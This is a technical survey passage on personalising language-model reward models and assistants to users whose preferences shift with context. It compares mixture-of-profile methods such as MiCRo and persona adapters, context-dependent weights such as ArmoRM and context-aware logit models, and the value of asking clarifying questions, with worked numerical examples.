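Reward models for language models can use the same mixture. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, put several reward heads on one frozen reward model of 3 billion parameters. A reward head is a scoring function, here just a weighted sum of the numbers that the frozen model computes for a reply. A router, a small neural network, reads the request q and gives each head k a weight f_k(q), with the weights adding up to 1. The predicted probability that reply a beats reply b is

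P(a over b) = Σ_k f_k(q) · σ(r_k(q, a) − r_k(q, b))

This is a latent class model that assigns a class to each individual comparison, with class shares that depend on the text of the request. The data don't record who made which comparison. The formula averages the heads' probabilities, not their scores, which matters when comparing such models with models that use continuous weights.

In the first stage, training minimises the average of −log P(a over b) across comparisons in which someone preferred a to b. A second term, 0.5 × Σ_k f_k log f_k, is lowest when all heads have equal weight, which discourages the router from sending everything to one head. Training does not require labels for the topic of each comparison. The heads specialise because a head that already explains some comparisons slightly better receives more of the training signal from them.

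Shen and colleagues justify the mixture with a theorem about the loss of a single reward function. Suppose that there are K groups of comparisons, each with its own preference probability p_k, and that every group makes up at least a fraction ρ of the comparisons for every request. Then any single reward function has a loss of at least

2ρK · (average variance of p_k across groups) + (loss that remains if the group is known)

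The proof expresses the extra loss as a divergence between each group's true probability and the shared prediction. Pinsker's inequality shows that this divergence is at least twice the squared difference between them. The average squared difference is smallest when the shared prediction is the average of the groups' probabilities, and it then equals their variance.

The running example has two groups with probabilities 0.881 and 0.119 and ρ = 0.5. The variance is 0.145, so the bound is 0.290 + 0.365 = 0.655, a little below the single logit's actual loss of 0.693.

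The theorem needs a repair because the variance in it, as defined, is always zero. Shen and colleagues average each group's probability over pairs of replies before they take the variance across groups. They also assume that both replies are independent draws from the same language model. Each order of a pair is then equally likely, so every group's average is exactly one half. Taking the variance for each pair first and then averaging fixes this and needs no new step in the proof.

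However, the theorem's bound measures the value of knowing which profile is active, which several heads alone do not provide. The proof uses only the fact that the prediction is the same for every group, so the bound also applies to a mixture that averages over its heads without knowing which group a comparison belongs to. In the example, that mixture also has a loss of 0.693.

#### The Hedge update

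The second stage tries to supply it. The router now reads the request together with a sentence about what the user wants, such as a demand for clear, easy-to-follow instructions. Shen and colleagues train it with Hedge, an algorithm for weighing the advice of several experts according to their record. For each labelled comparison, let p_k be the probability that head k gave to the preferred reply. The target weight for that head is

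ω_k = f_k · p_k^(1/τ) / Σ_j f_j · p_j^(1/τ)

and training moves the router's output towards these targets.

When the temperature τ is 1, this is exactly Bayes' rule for the posterior profile probability. The experiments set τ to 0.001 or 0.0001. At 0.001, if one head gives the preferred reply a probability of 0.60 and another gives it 0.59, the first head's weight is multiplied by about 20 million relative to the second's. In practice, the best head for each example gets almost all the weight, so the router learns to pick one profile and hardly blends them.

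#### Test results

The tests used two sets of comparisons: HelpSteer2, which has five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, and RPR, which has nine, such as scientific rigour and humour. Shen and colleagues made separate comparisons for each attribute and mixed them together, so the same pair of replies could appear with opposite labels. The router then learned from 50 labelled comparisons per attribute. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that each model got right.

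| Training data | Test data | Single reward | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | RPR | 65.9 | 78.4 | 82.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 78.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5 | 78.4 | 81.3 |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80.0 | 79.0 | 81.1 |

The large gain in the first row comes from attributes for which the single model had learned the preference backwards. On scientific rigour, that model was right a third of the time, compared with 81% for MiCRo. ArmoRM, a larger model trained on more than 500,000 detailed ratings, scored 84.0% on RPR but only 71.1% on HelpSteer2.

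In the last row, where the heads learned from preference-700K, a large general collection of comparisons, the single reward model reached 80.0% and MiCRo scored only about one point higher. The contradictions in the first row come partly from how the researchers built the training set. MiCRo also had a sentence stating what the user wanted, which the single model lacked, so part of its advantage comes from extra information.

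Routing was the weaker part of the system. On creativity, the best head was right 90% of the time, but MiCRo as a whole was right only 63% of the time, below the single model's 68%. Tripling the labelled examples for the router raised MiCRo's accuracy to 67%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested explicitly stated criteria, whereas real users often leave their wishes implicit.

### Mixtures that write the replies themselves

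MiCRo only scores replies. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) applies the mixture to DPO, so that each profile, or "expert", is a version of the language model that writes them. Training follows the EM steps above. The algorithm calculates the posterior probability that each expert explains a comparison, trains each expert with a DPO loss weighted by those probabilities, and then updates the experts' shares. The shares are the same for all requests in Mix-DPO, while a router sets them for each request in MoE-DPO. As in MiCRo, the latent expert is inferred separately for each comparison.

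The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In the first experiment, three experts learned to write film reviews from comparisons that rewarded positive sentiment, informativeness or grammar. Mix-DPO scored better than ordinary DPO on sentiment (0.654 against 0.610) and grammar (0.241 against 0.216), but worse on informativeness (0.326 against 0.363). The experts also specialised much less than the method is meant to make them. Their average posterior weights began at one third each and ended at about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. Fixing the weights at one third gave almost the same scores, so learning them added little.

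In the second experiment, MoE-DPO wrote film and book reviews. Its router initially told the two apart with about 65% accuracy. Sentiment scores rose from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. Because the goal was positive reviews in both cases, the result supports using specialised experts for different subjects but is little evidence about a user who wants opposite things in different contexts.

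Bohne and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two extensions that would bring the method closer to modelling one person with several profiles. One is a router that also takes information about the user as input, and the other is hidden Markov mixtures.

### Persona Learning from Feedback

The methods described so far learn their profiles from choices. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a fixed catalogue. The researchers read what 1,167 people had written about how an assistant should behave and grouped the common styles into four "personas". The personas form two pairs of opposites: warm or impersonal, and concise or thorough. A separate tutoring experiment used two other personas, direct instruction and interactive guidance.

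Each persona has its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a language model whose own parameters stay frozen. Training the concise adapter, for example, starts with the adapted model answering a request without any instruction to be concise. A second model takes this answer and a short description of the persona, and writes a critique. Given the description and the critique, the frozen model then calculates target probabilities for each next word fragment of the answer, and training moves the adapter's probabilities towards them. A gate leaves out answers that the second model accepts, so that training doesn't keep changing answers that are already good.

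A router reads each request and selects at most one persona from each pair. It was trained with supervision on thousands of requests that another model had reworded to express a known preference. On 499 test requests, it chose exactly the right persona or combination 426 times, or 85%. Many of these requests hint at the answer, as in "Keep it friendly and short, please!", so the result does not show that a router could recognise an unstated situation.

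A request can call for two personas at once, such as warm and concise. In validation tests of such pairs, a judge model compared the combined adapters with the frozen model, whose instructions described both personas. Counting ties as half a win, the adapters' win rate was 39% when they were simply added, 50% when they were averaged, and 70% under a weighted rule that adds 0.75 of each wanted adapter and subtracts 0.25 of each opposite. For pairs that included thoroughness, the weighted rule used a weaker setting for tone.

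With routing, the system won 74% to 77% of comparisons with any single persona used for every request. It won 62% of comparisons with a version that used the same router but put the persona's description into the instructions. When three people judged 96 of these last comparisons, its win rate was 56%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from picking the right persona, and a smaller amount from training the adapters.

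The tutoring experiment also tested changes of profile within a conversation, with simulated students switching their preferred teaching style without warning between the second and seventh turn. The router picked the new persona at the first opportunity in 39.8% of 1,000 dialogues and never picked it in 33.8%. But student satisfaction recovered from 62.5% at the switch to 74.3% on the next turn, almost equal to the 74.7% of a system that knew about the switch in advance. The router had learned only from students with constant preferences, whereas a hidden Markov model would include the possibility of a switch from the start.

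Routing serves a user with only one profile less well, because the system still allows for another. For students who always wanted direct instruction, the routed system won only 44% of comparisons with a tutor that always used direct instruction.

### Recommenders with several interests per user

Recommender systems had a similar problem earlier. Many represent a user with a vector, a list of numbers that places the person near the items they may like. Averaging a person's interests into one vector can place them near items that match none of those interests. In an example from a 2020 paper by Aditya Pal and colleagues at Pinterest, the average of a user's interests in painting, shoes and science fiction was closest to an image about energy-boosting breakfasts. Their system, PinnerSage, instead stored several vectors for each user. It grouped the images a person had recently engaged with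 into clusters and kept one real image to represent each cluster.

In 2022 Pinterest went back to one vector per user with PinnerFormer, which produces the vector using a neural network that learns to predict the person's later actions. One vector is easier than dozens to feed into the models that rank items. Several vectors remain attractive for the earlier step of finding candidates in a huge catalogue, and in 2025 Pinterest engineers described a new system that uses them for that step.

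Recommender systems are an imperfect comparison for assistants. A page of recommendations can include shoes, paintings and science fiction, so the system does not need to identify which interest is active. An assistant usually gives one reply, so it has to choose between a long one and a short one.

### The case for a few profiles

People can understand a short list of profiles much more easily than a covariance matrix of preference weights. The classes of New Zealand drivers make sense to someone who has never seen the formulas, and the concise persona's description begins "You keep it short and plain".

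Profiles are also easy to edit. A user who sees that the work profile includes formal greetings could remove them without changing the study profile. Developers benefit in the same way. Shen, Yao and colleagues warn that heads learned without labels may pick up harmful preferences, and suggest switching off any head that scores unsafe replies too highly. A single reward function would have no separate part to switch off.

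The strongest practical argument for this view is that it reduces the data needed from each new user. Many users can contribute to learning each profile. Once a system has a good catalogue, it only has to find out which of a few known profiles applies, rather than estimate a new user's weights from nothing, so it needs only a handful of that user's choices. In the running example, two long replies in a row put the study profile at 98%. Persona Learning from Feedback goes furthest in this direction, as it trains nothing for the individual user.

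### How many profiles, how sharp, and whose

Analysts choose the number of profiles using criteria that reward fit and penalise extra parameters. They cannot start with many profiles and use a standard test to check whether each is necessary, because if a profile's share is zero, its weights could be anything. The criteria can disagree, as they did for the 100 electricity customers, where one common criterion favoured five classes and another favoured seven.

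Defenders reply that a system needs only a useful number of profiles, not the true number. In MiCRo's tests, using too few heads reduced accuracy, while extra heads barely reduced the best head's performance, though the router needed more labelled examples. The ten heads trained on RPR overlapped heavily. Three did well on clarity, rigour and factual accuracy and poorly on creativity, six did roughly the reverse, and one was in between. Merging similar heads, as Shen, Yao and colleagues propose, might leave two or three profiles that a user could recognise. This is a good answer if the goal is prediction, but it weakens any claim that the profiles are real features of a person's mind.

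A user may also want something between two profiles, for example when revising at the office. Giving each profile a posterior probability of 50% expresses uncertainty about whether the user wants a long or a short reply, which is different from a preference for a medium one. Suppose that the user can also choose a reply of medium length, halfway between the other two, and that each option's probability is proportional to e raised to its utility. The study profile gives the short, medium and long replies probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, and the work profile gives the reverse. An equal mixture gives 38%, 24% and 38%, so the medium reply is the least likely choice even though it may be what this user wants.

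The model can add a third profile for occasions that fall between two existing ones, which works if those occasions are common and similar to one another. It can also combine profiles before writing the reply, as the weighted adapters do, but it has to learn how much of each to use. If there are many intermediate cases, the person's preferences are easier to describe with a continuous scale than with a list of profiles.

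A shared catalogue also risks stereotyping users, because it describes only the people who were numerous enough to shape it. When Shen, Xia and colleagues grouped their participants, the group that wanted the assistant to ask clarifying questions was too small to train a persona, so the catalogue has none for them. The personas also leave out any requirement that fewer than 20% of a group expressed. They warn that personalisation can reduce users to coarse categories, and advise against using their method for high-stakes profiling.

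As safeguards, the catalogue describes styles of reply rather than demographic groups, and the system falls back on the unmodified model when no persona scores highly enough. Letting users write or correct their own profiles would help more, since a person who wants clarifying questions could say so. Profiles learned only from a user's own choices would avoid borrowed assumptions altogether, but they would lose the main practical advantage because each profile would need enough data from that one person.

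## The view that preferences shift continuously with context

Supporters of continuous weights treat a person's weights as a function of the context. An analyst describes the situation with numbers, such as the hour or the time left before a deadline, and calculates the weights from them. A short list of profiles may have no entry for someone revising in a quiet hour at the office, but supporters of this view see no need to add one. Gârbacea lists the type of task, its urgency and the user's state among the things an assistant should adapt to, and urgency, at least, comes in degrees.

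The in-between case is where this view has most to offer. Suppose that replies have a length of 0 (short), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (long), and that a reply loses utility as it moves away from the user's ideal length m:

utility = −2 × (length − m)²

As in the running example, the utility of the long reply minus that of the short reply is +2 for studying (m = 1) and −2 for work (m = 0). If revising at the office puts m at 0.5, the user picks the medium reply 45% of the time and each of the others 27%. An equal mixture of the study and work profiles would give the medium reply only 35%. When the square is multiplied out, the model is still a logit with ordinary weights. The weight on squared length stays at −2, while the weight on length is 4m, which rises from 0 for work to 4 for studying.

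### Predicting the shift from the context

The two-level mixed logit gave each person's weights a random deviation on every occasion. Łukawska, Jensen and Rodrigues (2022), in *Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model*, replaced that deviation with one that the context predicts:

β_nt = β_n + μ(c_t)

Here β_n holds person n's own weights, which vary between people as in the standard mixed logit. The list of numbers c_t describes the context of choice occasion t, and μ is a small neural network that turns this list into a shift for each weight. The shifted weights then go into the usual logit formula. The researchers fit the network and the distribution of personal weights together, using variational Bayes.

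Choice modellers already had a simpler tool for this, the interaction term, which multiplies a feature by a context variable and gives the product its own weight. A reply's utility might then include both β × length and δ × length × (1 if at work, 0 if not). This works well with one or two context variables, but the number of terms grows quickly. Covering every combination of two yes-or-no variables takes three extra terms for each feature, and covering every combination of ten takes 1,023. The network takes only the variables themselves as inputs, and it can also learn curved relationships, such as a weight that changes quickly with the first drops of rain and then levels off.

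### Simulated routes and real bicycle trips

Łukawska and colleagues first tested the model on simulated travellers, whose true weights they knew. Each of the 500 travellers chose 50 times among nine routes with four features. Two yes-or-no context variables raised everyone's weight on the fourth feature from 2 to 3, 4 or 5, depending on the combination. The researchers compared a standard mixed logit without context, the same model with interaction terms, and the model with the neural network.

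In a second simulation, one context variable could take any value from 0 to 3, and its effect rose steeply at first and then flattened out. The table shows how well each model predicted 5,000 held-back choices made by people already in the data. The log loss is the reported log-likelihood divided by the number of held-back choices.

| Simulated context | Measure | No context | Interaction terms | Neural network |
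|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two yes-or-no variables | Mean probability of the chosen route | 0.367 | 0.545 | 0.542 |
| Two yes-or-no variables | Log loss | 1.126 | 0.735 | 0.715 |
| One continuous variable, one yes-or-no | Mean probability of the chosen route | 0.414 | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| One continuous variable, one yes-or-no | Log loss | 1.040 | 0.743 | 0.696 |

Most of the gain comes from observing the context at all. In the first simulation, a model with interaction terms achieved 95% of the network's reduction in log loss and gave the chosen route a slightly higher probability on average than the network did. In the second it still achieved 86%, even though the researchers gave that model only whether the continuous variable was above zero. Knowing when weights vary helped a great deal here, whereas Krueger and colleagues had found that knowing only that they vary did not help to predict a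 known person's next choice.

Leaving out the context also distorted the estimates of weights that did not depend on it. The true weight on the first feature was −10 for everyone in every context. The network estimated it at −10.1, but the model without context estimated it at −6.3. As with the simulated car buyers, the model without context treated the unexplained variation as noise, which here shrank the weights.

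The researchers had designed the simulated context to have a strong influence. They also used 119,448 real trips by 8,555 cyclists in the Copenhagen area, recorded by GPS in head-protection devices. The context variables were darkness, the amount of rain in the hour before the trip, and whether the trip was for a practical purpose or for leisure. Adding them raised the mean probability of the chosen route from 0.242 to 0.264 and the share of correct predictions from 38.4% to 40.7%, a much smaller gain than in the simulations. The comparison also didn't include a version with interaction terms or use held-back trips, so it shows that context improved the fit, but not that a neural network was necessary.

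The estimated shifts are plausible. In daylight, distance weighed about 25% more heavily on practical trips than on leisure trips, and cyclists were less drawn to routes near water after dark. Even a little rain markedly changed the weight on distance, an uneven response that separate dry and wet profiles would obscure. Estimation took 47 minutes, compared with 39 for the model without context.

### What an imperfect cue is worth

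An assistant seldom observes the user's situation directly. It has cues, such as the time, the app in use or the wording of the request. Suppose that a cue indicates whether the user with an exam and an office job is studying or working, and that it is right 90% of the time in both settings. Without the cue, whichever length the assistant chooses will be the one the user prefers only half the time. If the assistant follows the cue, the probability of giving the preferred reply is

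0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119 = 0.805

or 80.5%. A perfect cue would raise it to 88.1%, so the imperfect one delivers four fifths of the possible gain. A cue that is right 70% of the time gives 65.2%.

The cue's error rate also affects the weights that a model should learn. When the cue indicates studying, the weight on length that best predicts the user's choice is 1.42, because σ(1.42) is 0.805. The user's weight while studying is 2, and the model's weight is lower only because the user may be at work. An intermediate weight, like an equal mixture of two profiles, may therefore reflect doubt about the context rather than a taste for medium-length replies.

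### Named objectives and a router: ArmoRM

In reward models for language models, the available context is usually the text of the request. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, made the weights depend on it in ArmoRM, one of the models that MiCRo's developers later used for comparison. ArmoRM scores each reply on 19 named objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combines them into a weighted sum:

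R(q, a) = Σ_i g_i(q) · r_i(q, a)

Here r_i is the score of reply a on objective i, and g_i(q) is the weight that the router gives this objective for request q. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The router should give safety a large weight when a request could easily lead to an unsafe reply, and give helpfulness more weight when the request is for help with a maths problem.

Training has two stages. In the first, a linear layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model learns to predict ratings from eight datasets. Ratings contain information that comparisons lose. For example, a pair of replies rated 5 and 1 and a pair rated 3 and 2 would both become "the first is better". In the second stage, the router learns from ten sets of comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, while everything else stays frozen.

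Between the two stages, Wang, Xiong and colleagues correct for a bias towards long replies. Scores on most of the objectives rise with verbosity, so the researchers subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each, choosing the multiple that removes the correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This makes sense if raters overvalue length, but it treats length as a bias even for the student in the running example, who wants a long reply.

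ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons for testing reward models. The Bradley-Terry model it was built on scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM's largest gains over the Bradley-Terry model were on difficult chat comparisons (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3), while its score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. These figures do not isolate the benefit of the router, because ArmoRM also learned from extra ratings and comparisons.

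Two objectives, detail and brevity, could be enough to describe the user with two preferences. Suppose the long reply scores 2 points higher than the short one on detail and 2 points lower on brevity. If the weight on detail is g and the weight on brevity is 1 − g, the difference in the total is 4g − 2, which moves smoothly from −2 to +2 as g goes from 0 to 1. The model could then represent the student, the office worker and every state in between. However, the router in ArmoRM takes only the request as input, so if the student and the engineer ask about thermodynamics in the same words, they get the same weights.

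### Mixing inside the language model: Evolutionary Soups

Later work moved the router from the reward model into the language model that generates the replies. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) combines several experts, each an adapter trained for one objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. At every layer, a router uses the model's internal representation of the text so far to set how much of each expert to add. The mix can therefore change from one request to the next, and from one layer to the next for the same word.

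The user's preferences enter separately, as a list of weights on the objectives. Kong and colleagues do not feed this list to the router. They prepare 20 or 40 routers with different trade-offs and give each user the one that scores best under that user's weights. To find these routers, they use an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Start with randomly initialised routers.
2. Create new ones by combining the parameters of two existing routers and adding small random changes.
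3. Score all of them on a fresh sample of requests.
4. Discard any router that another one matches or beats on every objective, with at least one improvement.
5. From the rest, keep those that most extend the range of good trade-offs, and repeat from step 2.

Training on a fixed weighted sum can miss good compromises, and keeping a range of routers avoids this. If one router scores 10 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both, no pair of weights adding up to 1 gives the third router the highest sum. A user who cares most about the worse of the two scores would still choose it.

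Across three tasks, the method satisfied users' stated weights better on average than four other methods that adapt without retraining. Versions that used one mix for all layers or a router trained by gradient descent did much worse on the task where the researchers compared them. But on a task with three objectives (harmlessness, helpfulness and humour), training a separate model for each set of weights worked better, because mixing cannot go beyond what the frozen experts can do.

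In this design, the router responds to the request, but the user's trade-off stays the same until somebody selects another router. A user who wants humour at home and none at work would have to supply two sets of weights, which is equivalent to keeping two profiles.

Perhaps some objectives in this method should not be left to the user. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model gave practical advice when asked about hacking a computer network. With equal weights, it refused and pointed to legitimate resources, and with all the weight on safety, it gave a one-line refusal. Kong and colleagues warn that anyone with access to the experts and routers could easily obtain the less safe version.

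### Separating the context from the preference

ArmoRM and Evolutionary Soups have to infer the relevant context from the text itself. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) propose making that context explicit. They argue that a request only partly specifies what its author wants, so predicting a preference involves both working out the unstated context and judging the replies given that context.

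Let Δ_z be the true difference in utility between two replies in context z, and p(z) the probability of that context given the request. The overall difference is the average Δ = Σ_z p(z) · Δ_z. A model has its own estimates of both parts, marked with hats. Adding and subtracting Σ_z p(z) · Δ̂_z, and then taking absolute values, gives an upper bound on the model's error:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z) · |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| · |p(z) − p̂(z)|

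The first sum is the error in judging replies when the context is known. The second is the error in inferring the context, which matters more when the context makes a large difference.

In the running example, suppose that the user is studying and that the model's profiles are both exact, so the first sum is zero. If the model gives studying a probability of 90%, it estimates the difference as 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 instead of 2. The error of 0.4 equals the second sum. If it gives studying a probability of only 10%, the error is 3.6, even though both profiles are still exact.

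A more detailed context makes it easier to judge which reply is preferred, but the context itself becomes harder to infer. At the extreme, the context could be "the preferred reply is the first one", and the only task left would be to infer it. Pitis and colleagues suggest that annotators' time may be better spent describing contexts than ranking replies to ambiguous requests.

#### The preference-reversal data

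This approach only works if models can judge replies in a given context. To test that, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to create the Reasonable Preference Reversal data (RPR). Each pair of replies comes with two contexts that favour opposite replies. In one example, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about nutrition and history is better for a nutrition class, and one about the food industry is better for a business competition. MiCRo's developers later drew some of their comparisons from RPR.

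The context was either a criterion (a sentence about what the reply should do) or a scenario (a description of the situation behind the request). The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge got right.

| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 49 | 85.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion parameters | 51 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
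| The same model after training on RPR | 51 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| People, on 100 samples | not tested | 97.0 | 95.0 |

The scores without context are close to 50% by design, since every preference is paired with its opposite. The rest of the table shows that a model can learn to use a stated context almost perfectly, at least when another model wrote that context to determine which reply is preferred. Scenarios were harder than criteria for models without special training, because a scenario describes the situation without stating what it implies for the reply.

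Results on real comparisons were more modest. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and had GPT-4 guess a context from the request and the two replies. Adding this guess raised the specially trained model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 72.0% to 77.1%. When they also told GPT-4 which reply the person had preferred, its descriptions raised the trained model's accuracy to 90.9%, but such descriptions can give away the answer. The experiment does not show how much the true context would have helped.

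### Learning the weights from a user's history

The user's earlier choices may supply some of the missing information. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons according to five invented user profiles and infer each profile from some of those labels. Their trained model's average accuracy was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. However, each invented user had one profile throughout, so the test did not include anyone whose preferences changed with the situation.

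#### Variational reward factorization

Reward factorization uses a weighted sum like ArmoRM's, with scoring functions shared by everyone and weights based on each user's history. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of how certain those weights are. A network turns each of the user's past comparisons into a bell curve, whose centre represents a taste and whose width represents uncertainty. The method combines these curves into one, giving more influence to the narrower ones, then puts more weight on the scoring functions closest to the combined curve.

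For people who were not in the training data, the method needs only a few comparisons and calculates the weights in less than a millisecond, not counting the time the language model takes to read the comparisons. On PRISM, whose comparisons come from real people, it was right 61.8% of the time, against 60.1% for one reward model shared by everyone and 60.8% for the best competing method. On PersonalLLM, which uses simulated users, it scored 95.3% in the most varied setting, against 90.4% for the shared model. Its predicted probabilities were also more reliable. On PRISM, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

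The user's weights stay the same for every request, and Lee and colleagues leave request-specific adaptation for future work. Their formula for combining comparisons also handles contradictions badly. If one comparison puts the user's taste at +2 and another puts it at −2, with equal confidence, the combined estimate is 0 with half the variance of either one, so the estimate becomes more certain even though the comparisons contradict each other. For the user with an exam and an office job, the formula would assign high confidence to a middle value that suits neither setting.

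#### Test-time training

A simpler way to use a history is to paste the past comparisons into the model's input. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that when small reward models were trained on such inputs, their predictions depended little on which reply the user had preferred. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history should describe a user with the opposite taste, but it changed only 14% of the initially correct predictions.

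Their alternative, test-time training, writes the history into a small part of the model's own parameters. For each past comparison, the model computes a vector k⁺ for the request with the chosen reply and k⁻ for the request with the rejected one. It then updates a matrix W:

W ← W + η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here v is a fixed direction linked to high rewards and η sets the step size. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of each update, and 78% of initially correct predictions changed after the swap.

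The researchers tested the method on three sets of simulated users. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions with a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| History in the input | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Best other method | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| Test-time training | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

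Each user again gets a single set of adapted parameters, but these do not have the same effect on every reply. In the simplified one-layer case that Wang, Zhao and colleagues analyse, the history changes the score of a new reply with vector k in proportion to

Σ_i (k_i⁺ − k_i⁻) · k

A past comparison therefore matters most when the new request and reply resemble the old ones. In principle, a user's choice of long replies to physics questions could raise the scores of other long physics replies and barely change the scores of emails to a manager. The weights would then depend on the context without anyone having to define it. The tests did not include users whose preferences reverse between situations, and testing such users would be the natural next experiment.

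### Contexts that the training data did not cover

A function learned from past contexts may predict poorly in new ones. Łukawska and colleagues reply that their network is trained on everyone's data, so it can predict how a person will react to rain even if that person has never cycled in it. In their second simulation, the network also followed the true curve beyond the range of the data. But this was an easy test, because the true effect had already levelled off there, and the type of network they used also levels off far from its training data.

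Results from reward models are less encouraging. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on one collection of requests and used them on another. They generated up to 405 replies to each request, picked the one the reward model scored highest, and scored it again with a stronger reward model. With one leading method, the selected replies got worse as the number of candidates grew. Training the same network on both comparisons and ratings of separate attributes held up better, which supports the use of named objectives. Evolutionary Soups is similarly limited, because its guarantees cover only requests like those in the training data.

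One safeguard is to make the shift smaller when a context is unfamiliar, so that the system falls back on the person's average weights. In new situations, it would then do no worse than a system with a single profile.

### Shifts that differ from one person to another

In the model of Łukawska and colleagues, a given context shifts everyone's weights by the same amount. Before an exam, some students want long explanations and others want flashcards. If the weight on length shifts by +4 for half of them and by −4 for the other half, the common shift is zero, and the model would show no effect of exams. The bicycle study may contain a case like this. The weight on low-rise urban areas varied widely between cyclists, with an estimated standard deviation of 5.0, but the context shifted it by less than 0.1. Context may hardly matter there, or it may push different cyclists in different directions.

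Łukawska and colleagues suggest adding facts about the person, such as age, to the network's input. This would help only if those facts distinguish the people who want explanations from those who want flashcards. A person's history is a better guide, and *EXACT* uses it. The system has a list of 42 words, such as "concise", "formal" and "empathetic". For each of a user's past comparisons, it picks the three that best explain why the user preferred one reply. When a new request arrives, the system finds the most similar past request and adds its three words to the language model's instructions.

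With Llama-3.1-8B, this method predicted 66.6% of choices correctly on PRISM, against 57.2% when the model had the user's whole history in its input. On a set of comparisons between summaries, it predicted 65.1% correctly, against 57.5%. Retrieving words from a similar request also worked better than using the same words for every request. Each test used only 10 users, though the researchers repeated it with three different samples.

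The accompanying theorem offers less support than the experiments. It shows that a system can find the right topic if topics are far enough apart and the user has made enough requests about each. It concerns the numerical representation of requests, however, and takes for granted that preferences follow topics. Someone who asks the same question at home and at the office would get the same three words in both places. (CUPID, a benchmark for assistants, tests whether they can infer preferences that depend on context from earlier conversations.)

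### Weights that are hard to inspect

Although a neural network has no list of profiles for a user to read, its defenders can point out that anyone can enter a context and inspect the resulting weights. Łukawska and colleagues did this when they compared cyclists' weights in daylight and darkness. In ArmoRM, each weight also belongs to a named objective, so a developer can immediately recognise the problem if verbosity accounts for most of a reply's score.

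These checks show how the system behaves in one context at a time. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the inner workings of reward models, can describe many of them with a single direction in the model's internal representation along which rewards rise. It does not treat any single direction as exact for ArmoRM, because the router changes the effective direction with every request. Instead, it uses an average as an approximation or analyses the 19 objectives separately.

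Users have a harder problem than developers, because they need to correct the system as well as understand it. Someone who dislikes formal greetings at work could delete them from a work profile, but would not know which of a network's parameters to change. Written descriptions are a compromise between profiles and parameters. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses the user's history and current request to write a description of what the user wants in this situation, followed by criteria for scoring the replies. The description can change with every request, so there is no fixed list of profiles. Because it is in plain language, a user could see that the system had mistaken an evening of revision for office work, and say so.

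## The view that the system should ask

Even an assistant with a perfect model of a user's preferences has to guess when neither the request nor its context shows which situation applies. The user knows and can answer in a word, so supporters of asking conclude that an assistant should sometimes ask instead of refining its guess.

### The value of asking

A question is worth asking if it improves the reply by more than it costs the user. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the improvement as

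V(a) = E_o[ max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max_y E(U(y) | h)

where h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's answer, y is a possible reply and U(y) is what that reply is worth to the user. The first term is the expected value of the best reply after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The second is the expected value of the best reply now. The difference is the value of asking, and the system should ask when it exceeds the cost of the question.

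Suppose the user from the running example gains one unit of value from the reply they prefer and nothing from the other, and always answers correctly when asked whether they are studying or working. If the assistant asks, it gives the preferred reply 88.1% of the time. The value of asking depends on how often it could have given that reply without the answer.

| What the assistant knows | Success without asking | Success after asking | Value of asking | Ask at a cost of 0.1? |
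|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the situation | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.381 | Yes |
| A cue that is right 70% of the time | 0.652 | 0.881 | 0.229 | Yes |
| The user has just chosen one long reply in this session | 0.790 | 0.881 | 0.091 | No |
| A cue that is right 90% of the time | 0.805 | 0.881 | 0.076 | No |

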